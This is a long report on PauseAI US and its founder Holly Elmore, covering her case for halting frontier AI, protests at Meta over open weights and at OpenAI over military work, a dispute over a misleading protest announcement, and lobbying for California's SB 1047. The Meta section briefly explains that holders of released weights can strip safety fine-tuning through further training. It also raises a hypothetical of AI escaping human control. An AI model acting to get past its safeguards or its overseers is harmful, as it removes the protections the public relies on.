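# PauseAI US under Holly Elmore: from protests at Meta and OpenAI to lobbying legislators

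## Who Holly Elmore is and why she took the case for a pause to the public

Holly Elmore is the founder and executive director of PauseAI US, a small American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at any given time) until it is safe to continue. The group tells prospective supporters, "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." It proposes an international treaty to halt the training of models more powerful than today's.

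Elmore earned a doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard and then worked on wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities, according to the episode notes of London Futurists' *What's your p(Pause)?*. She also belonged for about a decade to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and organised for it at Harvard from 2014 to 2020. Many people in the movement worried about AI, so she knew the arguments, but she did no work on them herself until April 2023. She had once asked why nobody took the matter to the public. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an interview from mid-2026, she told Liron Shapira that she remembered hearing that the idea sounded too weird, that it made the community look bad, and that technical people had better just fix the problem themselves.

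### The March 2023 letter and the two organisations

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The polling caught Elmore's attention. In the week after the letter, YouGov found that 58 to 61% of American adults favoured a pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and got 51%. Even the lower figure cast doubt on the old assumption that the public would never understand. Elmore recalled in *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an early 2024 interview with The Inside View, that going to the public seemed the obvious next move, that others were less keen than she had expected, and that she ended up doing it herself. She wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to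 EA*, her farewell to effective altruism from the end of 2025, that she had to quit her job to do it.

Others were also campaigning for a pause. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI Global in the Netherlands in May 2023, and Longterm Wiki lists a protest at Microsoft in Brussels that month. For a while, Elmore had no organisation. In autumn 2023, the forum writer jacobjacob introduced her in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* as "an independent AI Pause organizer" who had already held a protest at Meta and had another coming up.

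*The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview introduction from December 2025, dates the start of PauseAI US only to "2023/2024". The legal page of PauseAI Global lists it as a Californian public benefit corporation registered on 24 January 2024. Elmore's first protests therefore took place before PauseAI US was registered. The Dutch foundation behind PauseAI Global gives its own founding date as 13 February 2024, nine months after the campaign started and twenty days after the American registration. PauseAI US is a separate charity with its own leadership. PauseAI Global describes the whole as a network in which national organisations run their own campaigns while it coordinates.

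That loose arrangement broke down in 2026, when PauseAI Global announced that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". The dispute was over how Elmore talks about people who work at AI companies.

### Why a halt, and why ask the public

Elmore's case begins with the demand that AI companies show a new model is safe before they train it. At present, they may build stronger models until somebody shows that the product is too dangerous. She bases this demand on what developers don't know, more than on any forecast. She argues that they cannot tell in advance what a more capable model will do, and that a system that outmatches people, with aims nobody knows how to set, could do harm without any ill will. When a listener to the 2024 interview asked how much safety research would be enough, she said she could imagine dropping the campaign if researchers could predict a model's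 behavior from its weights (its learned numerical parameters) without running it. She would not name a sum of money or a number of researchers, because the problem may have no solution.

In that case the pause would never end, and Elmore accepts this. She said that after fifty years without progress, it would be fairly clear that one should stop. When the blogger Scott Alexander sorted the positions in a 2023 debate on pausing, she asked him to file her under "stop". So "pause" is a slightly soft word for what she wants. It also leaves open who decides that a model is safe, and by what test. Elmore says governments should decide, but that doesn't settle what the test should be.

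A rival proposal in that debate was the "surgical pause", which meant continuing to build for now, learning from the models, and stopping just short of the danger. Elmore thinks this makes no sense as policy because nobody knows where the danger begins, and anyone who did would already have solved much of the problem. She also argues that if a pause started that late, a single cheat with enough chips could cross the threshold, whereas an earlier pause would leave some margin. And winning support takes an unknown number of years, so a campaign that waits for the right moment will probably miss it.

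Elmore argues that ordinary people should have a say in AI because recognising its dangers mostly doesn't take the expertise needed to build it. She told The Inside View that she came away from every leafleting session and protest surprised at how much passers-by already understood. She describes their reasoning as "that sounds really powerful. I'm not okay with that." She concedes that some of them have no realistic picture of how the harm would come about, but she doesn't think they need one. She doesn't think they need to believe in human extinction either, because losing control to something more capable is bad enough. In her view, the public should say what it wants a law to achieve, and legislators and specialists should argue over the text.

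Polls favor her position. In a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute in August 2023, 82% of American adults wanted to go slowly and deliberately with AI, and 82% distrusted technology executives to regulate themselves. But answering a poll takes no commitment, and Elmore is in a hurry partly because she expects the support to soften. Once people have a few uses for AI that they like, she thinks, they will feel warmer towards it whatever they think of the risk. Her example was Replika, a companion app whose users felt they had lost their partners after a software update.

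*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that a mass campaign should not open with extinction, because people who are concerned about it won't necessarily call a legislator. The article takes this position even though it cites evidence that answers a common complaint against campaigns like Elmore's. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 British and American participants, stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about nearer harms.

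Elmore's argument ends with the alternative, quiet influence inside the companies, which she grants once made sense. For ten years or so, politicians would have thought anyone who raised AI risk was crazy, so people who worried about it befriended the builders instead, and many took jobs with them. After ChatGPT that reason no longer held, but they kept to the same approach out of habit. She soured on it in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and safety staff joined others in publicly backing him. The board's power to dismiss him was supposed to be the safeguard. She allowed that the safety staff may have had reasons to sign the letter for his return (Microsoft might have hired everyone, and would then have needed a safety team too), but they "lost hero safety status" with her.

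She adds that the arrangement confuses outsiders, who don't understand why people who warn of disaster would take a salary from the company risking it. She compares it to climate activists and oil executives dating and going to the same parties. Outside pressure would also help the insiders, because evaluators who need a company's permission to examine a model have little bargaining power until the public starts asking for the results. The OpenAI episode shows where loyalties went in one crisis, but it doesn't show that safety staff have no effect in ordinary weeks. Elmore thinks their absence would be no great loss, but she offers little that could be used to test that view.

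### The Overton window and the radical flank

Elmore does not expect to win the treaty outright, at least not soon, but she thinks the campaign is worthwhile even if she never does. She relies partly on shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians treat as acceptable to discuss. If somebody credible demands a full halt, licensing or compulsory testing starts to look like a sensible compromise. In late 2025 she complained that effective altruists see her approach as a desperate long shot, when in her view it is "a strategy that works at all doses".

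The Overton window on AI moved quickly in 2023. It is unclear whether campaigners moved it, because most of the shift came before there was much of a campaign. Elmore herself said in early 2024 that "this isn't even really something we did". Three years after the shift, there was still little evidence that her method worked. In the online discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a sceptic asked whether anyone had written up a convincing argument that harsh moral condemnation shifts the window. A defender of Elmore replied from personal observation that people rarely think certain thoughts until they see someone else think them in public.

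Elmore's other mechanism is the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more demanding groups change how people receive its moderate ones, for better or worse. She knows it from animal advocacy. All her life, she says, people have told her that her vegetarianism was fine as long as she wasn't PETA, the animal rights group famous for its stunts. They thought they were rejecting PETA, but their views on how people may treat animals had changed.

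*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 people on the animal rights and climate movements. Participants who read about a radical group alongside a moderate one supported the moderates more, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical tactics such as property destruction produced this effect, but a radical agenda did not. PauseAI US has a very demanding goal but pursues it through orderly protests, with permits and placards. Elmore rules out disruption for her own group, and says she expelled the people who went on to found Stop AI because they wanted to break the law and stage disruptive stunts. The 2022 result suggests that Stop AI would do more to make PauseAI US look moderate than PauseAI US could do for any other group. Earlier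 work by the same three researchers found that violence lowers support for the side that commits it, because onlookers judge that side unreasonable.

A radical flank can also harm neighbouring groups. After someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in April 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) described both groups as facing questions. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the accused had posted 34 messages on a public PauseAI chat server, and quotes the organisation's statement that it "unequivocally condemns this attack". Nobody seems to have measured how the episode affected public support for a pause.

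### Three objections

In 2023 Elmore called politicisation the biggest downside of going public. She imagined Donald Trump announcing that he wanted to "Pause AI" and everyone who disliked him turning against the idea overnight. She answered that AI would become political anyway, and that a broad coalition is harder to pigeonhole. A reader objected that politicisation comes in degrees and takes many forms, some of which leave room for sane debate, and wondered whether Microsoft executives would still have signed that year's public statement on extinction risk if the protests had begun six months sooner. The reader's argument is stronger, because even if AI will become political anyway, campaigners should still be careful about how much they add to it. PauseAI US does try to limit the damage by recruiting across parties, though the senator whom Shapira singles out as having taken up the cause,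 Bernie Sanders, is not a politically neutral figure.

On enforcement and China, Elmore argued in 2023 that frontier training needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, that Nvidia had a near monopoly on them, and that only a handful of companies were in the race, so inspectors would know where to look. She takes seriously one technical difficulty, usually called hardware overhang. If a pause caps computing power while researchers keep finding more efficient training methods, the next model after the cap is lifted or evaded could be a sudden leap instead of a small step, and experience with earlier models would be a poor guide to it. The pause could then cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Elmore replies that chip production and algorithm research would both slow once the biggest customers could no longer use them for frontier training, and that the rules would have to cover algorithms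 too. This is plausible, but it makes the pause a much larger undertaking than a cap on chips.

Elmore is impatient with the objection that China might not stop. She argues that if the technology is likely to kill us whoever builds it, refusing to stop because a rival might continue means choosing to "die earlier". She thinks the United States should show it is willing to stop first, because it leads, with a worldwide treaty as the goal. Her argument is hard to answer for anyone who shares her premise, but people who think the danger is modest and a Chinese lead would be serious have no reason to accept it. She said she has no special knowledge of China.

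The objection that has harmed her most concerns allies. By early 2024, people at other organisations were telling her privately that confronting the laboratories would hurt groups that needed good relations with them. Her position was still mild then. She had written in 2023 that there was no reason to rush to hostility, though she would not rule it out forever, short of violence. By late 2025 she was calling work at an AI laboratory "evil" and telling effective altruists that they had lost the plot. When one reader replied that this pushed sympathisers away, she told him he was "threatening not to care". Another commenter then pointed out that the reader had worked with her staff on a project supporting grassroots outreach to Congress.

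PauseAI Global rejected this approach in a 2026 statement: "We do not attack their character. We do not make humans the problem." Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to start the field of AI alignment, commented that in PauseAI Global's place he would be "frantic to sever ties". Several others, including some who dislike Elmore's manner, found the principle absurd, arguing that what people do is the best evidence of their character. The practical drawbacks of Elmore's approach are easier to see than the benefits. One commenter had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because her approach seemed to be the whole movement's, and *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* similarly warns that outsiders credit or blame the two organisations for each other's actions. But a commenter on her farewell post suspected that the antagonism is very good at attracting disillusioned effective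 altruists.

### What had changed by 2026

Elmore's demand is the same as in 2023, but her estimate of the danger has gone up. She told Shapira that she now puts the chance of disaster at 50 to 60%, though she dislikes thinking in such numbers and says any sizeable risk would be intolerable. She has also become more skeptical of technical safety work. In 2024 she might have stopped campaigning if there had been a breakthrough in understanding how models work internally. In 2026 she said she sees no solution to alignment, the problem of making AI act in people's interests, "that doesn't start with governance", because a machine able to do people great good can also do them great harm.

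Elmore now mostly writes off the safety insiders she once hoped to shame into quitting. According to the notes to Doom Debates' *These Effective Altruists Betrayed Me* (2025), an interview recorded that September, she said they care more about their standing in tech circles than about lowering the risk. She commented with one word, "Sellout", when the researcher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic two months later.

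Elmore had wanted a bill in Congress as early as February 2024, but she had also expected PauseAI US to spend much of its time protesting against the industry directly. In 2026 she moved from San Francisco to Washington and told Shapira that protest had "become less of our focus" than meetings between constituents and their representatives. She said the San Francisco protests, though small, had answered a question that any sensible onlooker would ask: if this is so dangerous, why is no one in the street?

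## 2023 to February 2024: the protests at Meta and OpenAI

### Meta, 29 September 2023

Elmore held her first protest on 29 September 2023 outside Meta's offices at 250 Howard Street in San Francisco. She told The Inside View that 25 people came. PauseAI Global includes the event in its list of past protests with the note "not officially PauseAI".

In her announcement, Elmore asked Meta to stop the "irreversible proliferation" of model weights, take the risks of AI seriously, and take responsibility for harms its models cause. Only the first request was specific enough for anyone to check whether Meta had complied.

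A model's weights amount to one very large file, which a fairly small program runs. OpenAI and Google kept their weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the models. This arrangement lets a company filter inputs and outputs, cut off a customer who abuses the model, or withdraw the model altogether. Meta published its weights. Anyone who downloads them can copy them and pass them on, so Meta can't shut the model down if it turns out a year later to be dangerous. Elmore made this point in the press release, insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023).

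The developer's safeguards don't restrict the new holder either. Companies teach a model to refuse harmful requests mostly by fine-tuning, a round of further training that adjusts the weights. Someone who has the weights can undo this with more training, for far less than the original training cost. The filters are separate software, which the holder can leave out. Meta had also released a base version of Llama 2, its newest model, with no safety fine-tuning. Elmore learned this from a commenter on her announcement, who pointed out that this version had no safeguards to remove.

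Meta had already failed once to limit who could get a model's weights. It offered the first LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, and the weights were on the open internet within weeks, according to an IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*.

In the press release, Elmore compared the proof of safety she wants from AI companies to the rules for medicines and aircraft. She also objected that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was not worried about bad actors getting hold of powerful AI. She described the result as "a Wild West where my good AI fights your bad AI".

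DailyAI's report on the protest, whose banner read "Don't open source doomsday", included no reply from Meta. The company had responded to fears of misuse in general terms by publishing a Responsible Use Guide alongside Llama 2. It also argued that sharing a trained model saves smaller organisations the cost of training their own and avoids the extra emissions. New America's *Responsible Use* objects that the guide places "a huge amount of trust on downstream developers". That is a serious weakness, because the protesters were worried about people who would not want to follow a guide.

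### The case for open weights, and the critics on Elmore's side

Defenders of open weights usually argue that they let outsiders inspect a technology that would otherwise belong to a few companies. Commenters under Elmore's announcement argued more specifically that open weights give safety researchers better models to experiment on, and that free models take income away from the leading laboratories, which might slow them down. They also argued that publishing Meta's models added little to the danger at the frontier, since those models trailed the best closed ones.

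The benefit to research is real, though it doesn't obviously require giving the weights to everybody. The claim about power is weaker. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argues in a piece for the AI Now Institute (2026) that people have extended to AI a reputation that open-source software earned, and that its virtues "do not cleanly map on to AI". She grants that running a model on one's own machines or examining its training data is useful, but doubts whether this reduces the concentration of power.

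The criticism that was harder for Elmore to answer came from people who agreed with her about future models. She had opened her announcement by calling Meta's frontier models "fundamentally unsafe". One critic replied that the models of 2023 were nowhere near as dangerous as those that most people in AI safety worried about, and that Llama had probably done more good than harm so far. He warned that if campaigners called such models unsafe, they would already have a record of false alarms when the real argument came in five or ten years. He advised her to protest against the policy of releasing weights, because of what later models might be able to do.

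Elmore answered that the models were already unsafe because of what people could do with them, and that later releases would be worse. A veteran of animal advocacy defended her on other grounds, arguing that the public hears "this company's AI is bad" whatever the wording, and that precision matters when somebody drafts a law. That may be true of passers-by, but legislators and journalists can look up what a campaign said three years ago. The campaign would also have lost nothing by using the critic's version, and DailyAI quotes Elmore using it herself when she warned that the policy would become more dangerous as the models became more powerful.

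Elmore's first draft also accused Meta of trading on the goodwill of the open-source movement. She based this on the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, which explains that an open-source licence may not discriminate against particular people or fields of activity, as Meta's terms did. The accusation was accurate, but it implied that Meta should make Llama more open, which the protesters opposed. A commenter asked what would happen if Meta did make Llama fully open. The protesters would have to come back the next week and complain that things were now worse. Elmore agreed that the point was too subtle for a protest and took it out where she could.

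Another commenter thought protest was the wrong tool. He argued that it works when nearly everyone already agrees and few are paying attention. Releasing a model to the public looks generous, he said, so protesting against it would make the closed companies, with their more advanced models, look good by comparison. Elmore replied that the public wanted AI slowed down and only needed to hear what sharing weights meant. But she found that hard to explain, even to well-informed people, and decided to use the simpler message of a pause at her next events.

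### What became of the demand on Meta

Meta continued its open approach to AI. In December 2024 Manohar Paluri, one of its vice presidents, told a conference audience that AI would progress in the coming decades only "if we go the open route" (Fortune, 2024).

Meta did change course for a few months in 2026. In April it released a new model, Muse Spark, with closed weights, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) describes as a pivot away from the earlier strategy. This followed an expensive overhaul of Meta's AI division to keep pace with its rivals. In August Meta returned to open weights. It released Muse Glimmer, a group of small models that run on a laptop, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published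 a 6,500-word essay the same day arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed open models to compete with China's.

Meta kept the promise on 15 October 2026. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives Muse Spark Open's size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) adds that the release came with support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so users could change the model's behaviour. The release did not include Muse Wonder, which Meta had launched that Monday. According to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), Meta said that Muse Spark Open was the weaker of the two models.

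Three years later, Meta was still doing what Elmore had asked it to stop, with a far stronger model. Futurum's *Meta Reopens Its Models* mentions that Zuckerberg gave Meta's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releasing models, which is the nearest thing to the "responsible release" she called for. Nolan attributes the return to open weights to competition with Chinese developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these accounts credits the 2023 protest for Meta's changes of direction.

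### Why OpenAI came next

Elmore thought the Meta protest had gone well, judging by the press coverage. Reporters showed so much interest that she could barely keep up, and she suspected that many of them already wanted to criticize or comment on Meta and were glad of an occasion. She also wondered whether it had helped that the protest may have been the country's first about AI safety, though PauseAI Global lists an earlier one at OpenAI's San Francisco office in May 2023.

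Her second event, on 21 October, drew less attention. It took place in a San Francisco park and was one of seven protests around the world aimed at the British government's AI safety summit. She concluded that a protest outside a company's office makes an easier story than one in a park about government policy. Each of her two protests had cost about $2,000, excluding her salary. One participant objected that this left out the protesters' time, which he valued at $100 an hour or more, for a total above $10,000.

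OpenAI was therefore a natural next target, and Elmore was planning a general protest there before any news about the military came out. She timed it for the end of the working day to reach the staff. She thought that OpenAI's employees had good pay, interesting work and general admiration, and that a protest could take away a little of the admiration. This might not move people already there, but it could put off some who were thinking of joining. Her interviewer doubted this. He said that millions of people online had cheered the company on during the board crisis of November 2023, and that a small crowd outside might only make employees angry.

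### The January 2024 policy change

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned customers from using its products for activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI rewrote the policy page that day without announcing it. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that the new version still prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and still gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer included the words "military and warfare". OpenAI said in a statement to The Washington Times (2024) that its policy also ruled out surveillance of communications.

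OpenAI's spokesman, Niko Felix, first said the rewrite was meant to make the rules clearer. In a second email he said the company also wanted "the ability to have these discussions" about national security work. Outside experts thought the new rules were looser. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who works on the safety of autonomous systems, said the emphasis had moved from safety to legality, and that plenty of military activity is legal. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, pointed out that a rule against weapons alone would still let OpenAI supply the command systems around them.

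Some of the work became public within a week. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) reported on 16 January that OpenAI was helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with a competition to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also helping. OpenAI had also held initial talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans, and none of the work known at the time involved combat.

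### OpenAI, 12 February 2024

The protest took place on a Monday evening outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. VentureBeat reported "dozens" of protesters. PauseAI US, which had registered a few weeks earlier, held it jointly with No AGI, a small group whose founder later helped to start Stop AI. Both groups wanted to halt the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can. PauseAI US would accept such a machine if someone could build it safely, but No AGI opposed building one at all, partly because it believed people would lose the meaning they find in work.

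Both groups also demanded that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients. Elmore connected this to the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, who had boasted months earlier that the board could fire him. Now OpenAI had gone back on a written policy as well. She asked what use such policies were if they never stopped the company from doing what it wanted, and concluded that regulation had to come from outside.

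Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* reported any answer from OpenAI.

### The dispute over the announcement

Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, sent Elmore a draft that same night accusing her side of misleading people, and then published it. The first version of the event description had wrongly said that OpenAI changed its charter, the company's founding statement of purpose. Elmore admitted the mistake. She explained that she had quoted the charter early in her drafting and then started using the word for another document too, until she half believed that OpenAI had done something more serious than it had. She found the error before the event, corrected the copies she could trace, added a note about the correction, and told the protesters in their group chat.

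Samin's main complaint still applied after the correction. The revised text still said that OpenAI had deleted its language on "military and warfare" and had then taken the Pentagon as a client, but left out that the known work was cybersecurity and that the ban on weapons remained. He reported that three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come to the protest because they thought OpenAI might be helping a war, and that one of his housemates lost interest in attending after learning the details.

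Elmore replied that she had planned the event before the military story broke. Ending the Pentagon work was its "small ask", a modest demand that gives reporters something current to write about. The "big ask" was always to pause AI, and she thought most onlookers would remember only that. She saw no reason to cancel or rework the event over a word she had already corrected. She also rejected Samin's call for effective altruists to set up a check on such messages, because PauseAI US did not answer to them.

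Samin is right about the omission. Anyone who reads about a deleted ban on warfare and then about a new client at the Pentagon will suppose that the client wants help with warfare. VentureBeat reported the two events in the same order without saying what the work was. The Decoder did mention cybersecurity, so the fact was easy to find. When another commenter calmly explained why an ordinary reader would be misled, Elmore largely agreed. She said she was chagrined and had been too close to the subject to see how it would look to a newcomer.

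Elmore must have known about what she left out. Samin had written to her about the wording at the end of January. In the Inside View conversation, recorded before the protest, she said she didn't know what the Pentagon work was, and a participant named Max told her that it was supposed to be cybersecurity tools and that OpenAI still ruled out weapons. Max still thought the protest was justified, because if nobody objected to one unannounced step towards military work, the next would come more easily. That is a good argument, and it would have taken only a sentence in the announcement. This doesn't prove that she meant to deceive anyone, and Samin later toned down his title.

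The "small ask" defence is only partly convincing. The same conversation confirms that the protest came first and the Pentagon demand second. Elmore said that they were really protesting against OpenAI because it was the leading developer, and that small demands felt "very performative" to her because she knew the company would refuse. But the event description put the Pentagon demand first, and people deciding whether to come could not have known that the organiser saw it as a way to attract press coverage.

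Samin went too far when he argued that the old policy had never prevented military work, because it covered only OpenAI's public products and the company could always have signed a separate contract. That may be correct under contract law. But Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told Bloomberg that the company had previously had "what was essentially a blanket prohibition on military", and that many people thought it would exclude the kind of work now under way. Semafor called the Pentagon projects a "dramatic change" from the earlier ban. Elmore was justified in saying that OpenAI had moved a boundary, but she should have explained to her readers how far it had moved.

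### OpenAI's military work after the protest

OpenAI moved further towards military work that year. Lazzaro (2024), in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, reports that OpenAI took on Carahsoft, a firm that helps companies sell to the government, in the hope of winning defence work. In August Microsoft and Palantir agreed to supply AI services, including OpenAI's GPT-4, to American defence and intelligence agencies on classified systems. By October, Lazzaro wrote, OpenAI was seeking military uses it had forbidden a year earlier. A week later, OpenAI (2024) said that its policies still prohibited harming people, destroying property and developing weapons, that it would internally review each national security project, and that democracies should lead in AI.

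Many staff left OpenAI in 2024, as Elmore had hoped some would. Lazzaro found no way to tell whether military work was a factor. Some of those who left cited safety, but most gave only the usual phrases about new opportunities.

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, after Anthropic had refused similar access. A boycott called QuitGPT followed. *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal*, a machine-written summary on the OECD's incident monitor, reports that more than 1.5 million people supported the boycott and that they feared autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The boycott repeated the demand of the February 2024 protest, with tens of thousands of times as many supporters and a much stronger factual basis. The summary attributes the boycott to the agreement and Anthropic's refusal, and does not mention the earlier protest.

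Max's warning about the next step had proved largely right, but the protest had not led OpenAI to give up any military work, and no report credits it with slowing the company down. In March 2026 a small crowd chanted outside the headquarters again, this time against robot wars and AI surveillance. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes people who were probably employees walking in and out, "studiously avoiding eye contact".

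## 2024 to July 2025: SB 1047 and the federal moratorium on state AI laws

Five days before the February 2024 protest at OpenAI, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill to place safety duties on companies that train very expensive AI models. Elmore expected OpenAI to refuse what PauseAI US was about to ask for, but elected officials would have to decide on the bill by a fixed date, and their constituents could try to influence that decision.

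### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes such models as so advanced that none was yet known to exist.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to protect a model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down quickly, and write a safety protocol that included tests, all before training began. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such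 harm remained. From 2026, outside auditors would check compliance every year.

The bill required developers to take reasonable care, so a careful developer would not be at fault just because something went wrong. The state's attorney general could sue over violations, but could seek these penalties only if the violation had done harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety: up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that just met the threshold, the first penalty could reach about $10 million.

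The bill fell far short of a pause. According to the committee's analysis, it neither set up a licensing system nor banned models above a certain size. A developer that followed its protocol and found no unreasonable risk could train a larger model. But the bill required developers to look for dangers before release, which is part of what Elmore asks for. Developers also had to explain in the protocol how their tests dealt with later changes to the model, including the removal of its safeguards, which the protesters had worried about with Llama.

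### The fight over the bill and the veto

Three groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. According to their press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, several unions, and Elon Musk. Anthropic helped shape the final amendments and thought the result good on balance, but Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reports that the company declined to endorse the bill explicitly.

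OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the state should regulate risky uses of AI and not the technology itself. It also argued that the bill would make developers liable for failing to foresee what other people did with their models. OpenAI wanted the federal government to set the rules, because it thought different laws in every state would be confusing. KQED reported that three Democratic members of Congress from the Bay Area, including Nancy Pelosi, had joined the effort to defeat the bill.

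Public opinion favoured SB 1047, although the size of the majority depended on how the question was worded. Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, reports that Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% on a question both sides agreed was fair. Both houses passed the bill at the end of August by at least three to one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill chose its targets by cost and computing power instead of actual risk. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using its model for something risky, and held large systems to strict standards even for basic functions. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe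 before acting.

Wiener complained that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Newsom had a point about the threshold. A state agency could have revised the computing figure from 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million floor, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less than that to train. But that was a reason to extend the bill to such models, and the veto left the expensive ones uncovered too. As Astral Codex Ten notes, hardly anyone on either side had been asking for tougher rules on small models.

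Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's compulsory audits and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

### What PauseAI US contributed

PauseAI US supported the bill through grassroots lobbying, getting constituents to contact their own legislators, but it was not among the organisations registered in support that June. Felix De Simone, its organising director, held workshops on the group's online chat server in which members of the public wrote to legislators. The group also organised calls and emails around the hearings in both houses.

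The bill was most at risk in the legislature on 15 August, when the Assembly's Appropriations Committee voted on it. In *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047!*, Elmore and De Simone (2024) asked people to urge the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, and its vice-chair, Kate Sanchez, to pass the bill without weakening it. The committee passed the bill, but with amendments that weakened it. These dropped a planned new regulatory body, replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care, and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred.

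One reader suspected that this was a limit of the method. He wrote that legislators' offices mostly tally calls for and against, so several hundred people asking to keep one particular clause might have achieved more than general support. Another said that when he called Wicks's office and stumbled through an explanation, the person who answered noted it down as support and wished him a great day.

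The version of the appeal on another forum, *Tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*, also mistakenly blamed lobbying and misinformation for the bill being "currently stalled" in committee. A commenter pointed out that California holds every bill that would cost the state more than a small sum until a single hearing, regardless of lobbying. Someone writing for the organisers replied that the error was honest and had worked against them by obscuring the best time to call. A critic answered that mistakes that keep favouring one side deserve a harsher name. The warning was fair, given the false statement about OpenAI's charter six months earlier, though the organisers did correct the text.

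The sponsors counted over 4,000 callers to the governor's office in September and over 7,000 signatures on a petition. By July 2025, PauseAI US had recorded just over 1,000 calls to officials across all its campaigns, and about half of those concerned the federal moratorium. Even if all the rest had been about SB 1047, the group would have supplied only a small part of the pressure. The coalition as a whole lost to opponents with closer ties to the governor.

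PauseAI US also worked with representatives of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. The union mainly wanted to protect its members from digital copies of their faces and voices, and PauseAI US tried to add catastrophic risk to its concerns. SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047, but a commentator quoted in Astral Codex Ten credits Encode Justice with recruiting more than a hundred of the union's members.

PauseAI US also worked with Gabriel Weil, a law professor, on a ballot initiative that would have bypassed the governor and put a version of SB 1047 to California's voters in 2026. The initiative would have made developers strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm their models caused even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. This would have given companies a reason to hold back a model whose behaviour they could not predict, which is close to Elmore's own argument. The initiative still needed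 funders in November 2024, and PauseAI US classed it among its more speculative projects.

### The first lobbyist in Washington

De Simone had turned to Congress before Newsom's veto. He had been in Washington since August 2024, and by November he had met with 16 congressional offices from both parties, focusing on members of science and technology committees. He planned to meet with more than 50 others over the next six months. His lobbying experience came from environmental campaigns in Massachusetts and California, where he had met with about 60 state legislative offices.

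He told congressional staff to think of advanced AI as a "doomsday device" rather than a weapon. Elmore answers the objection about China in much the same way. He compared a pause to the rules for aviation and nuclear power and called it "pro-safe innovation". To argue that a treaty could work, he pointed to nuclear agreements and ways of checking compliance, such as tracking chips and detecting large training runs.

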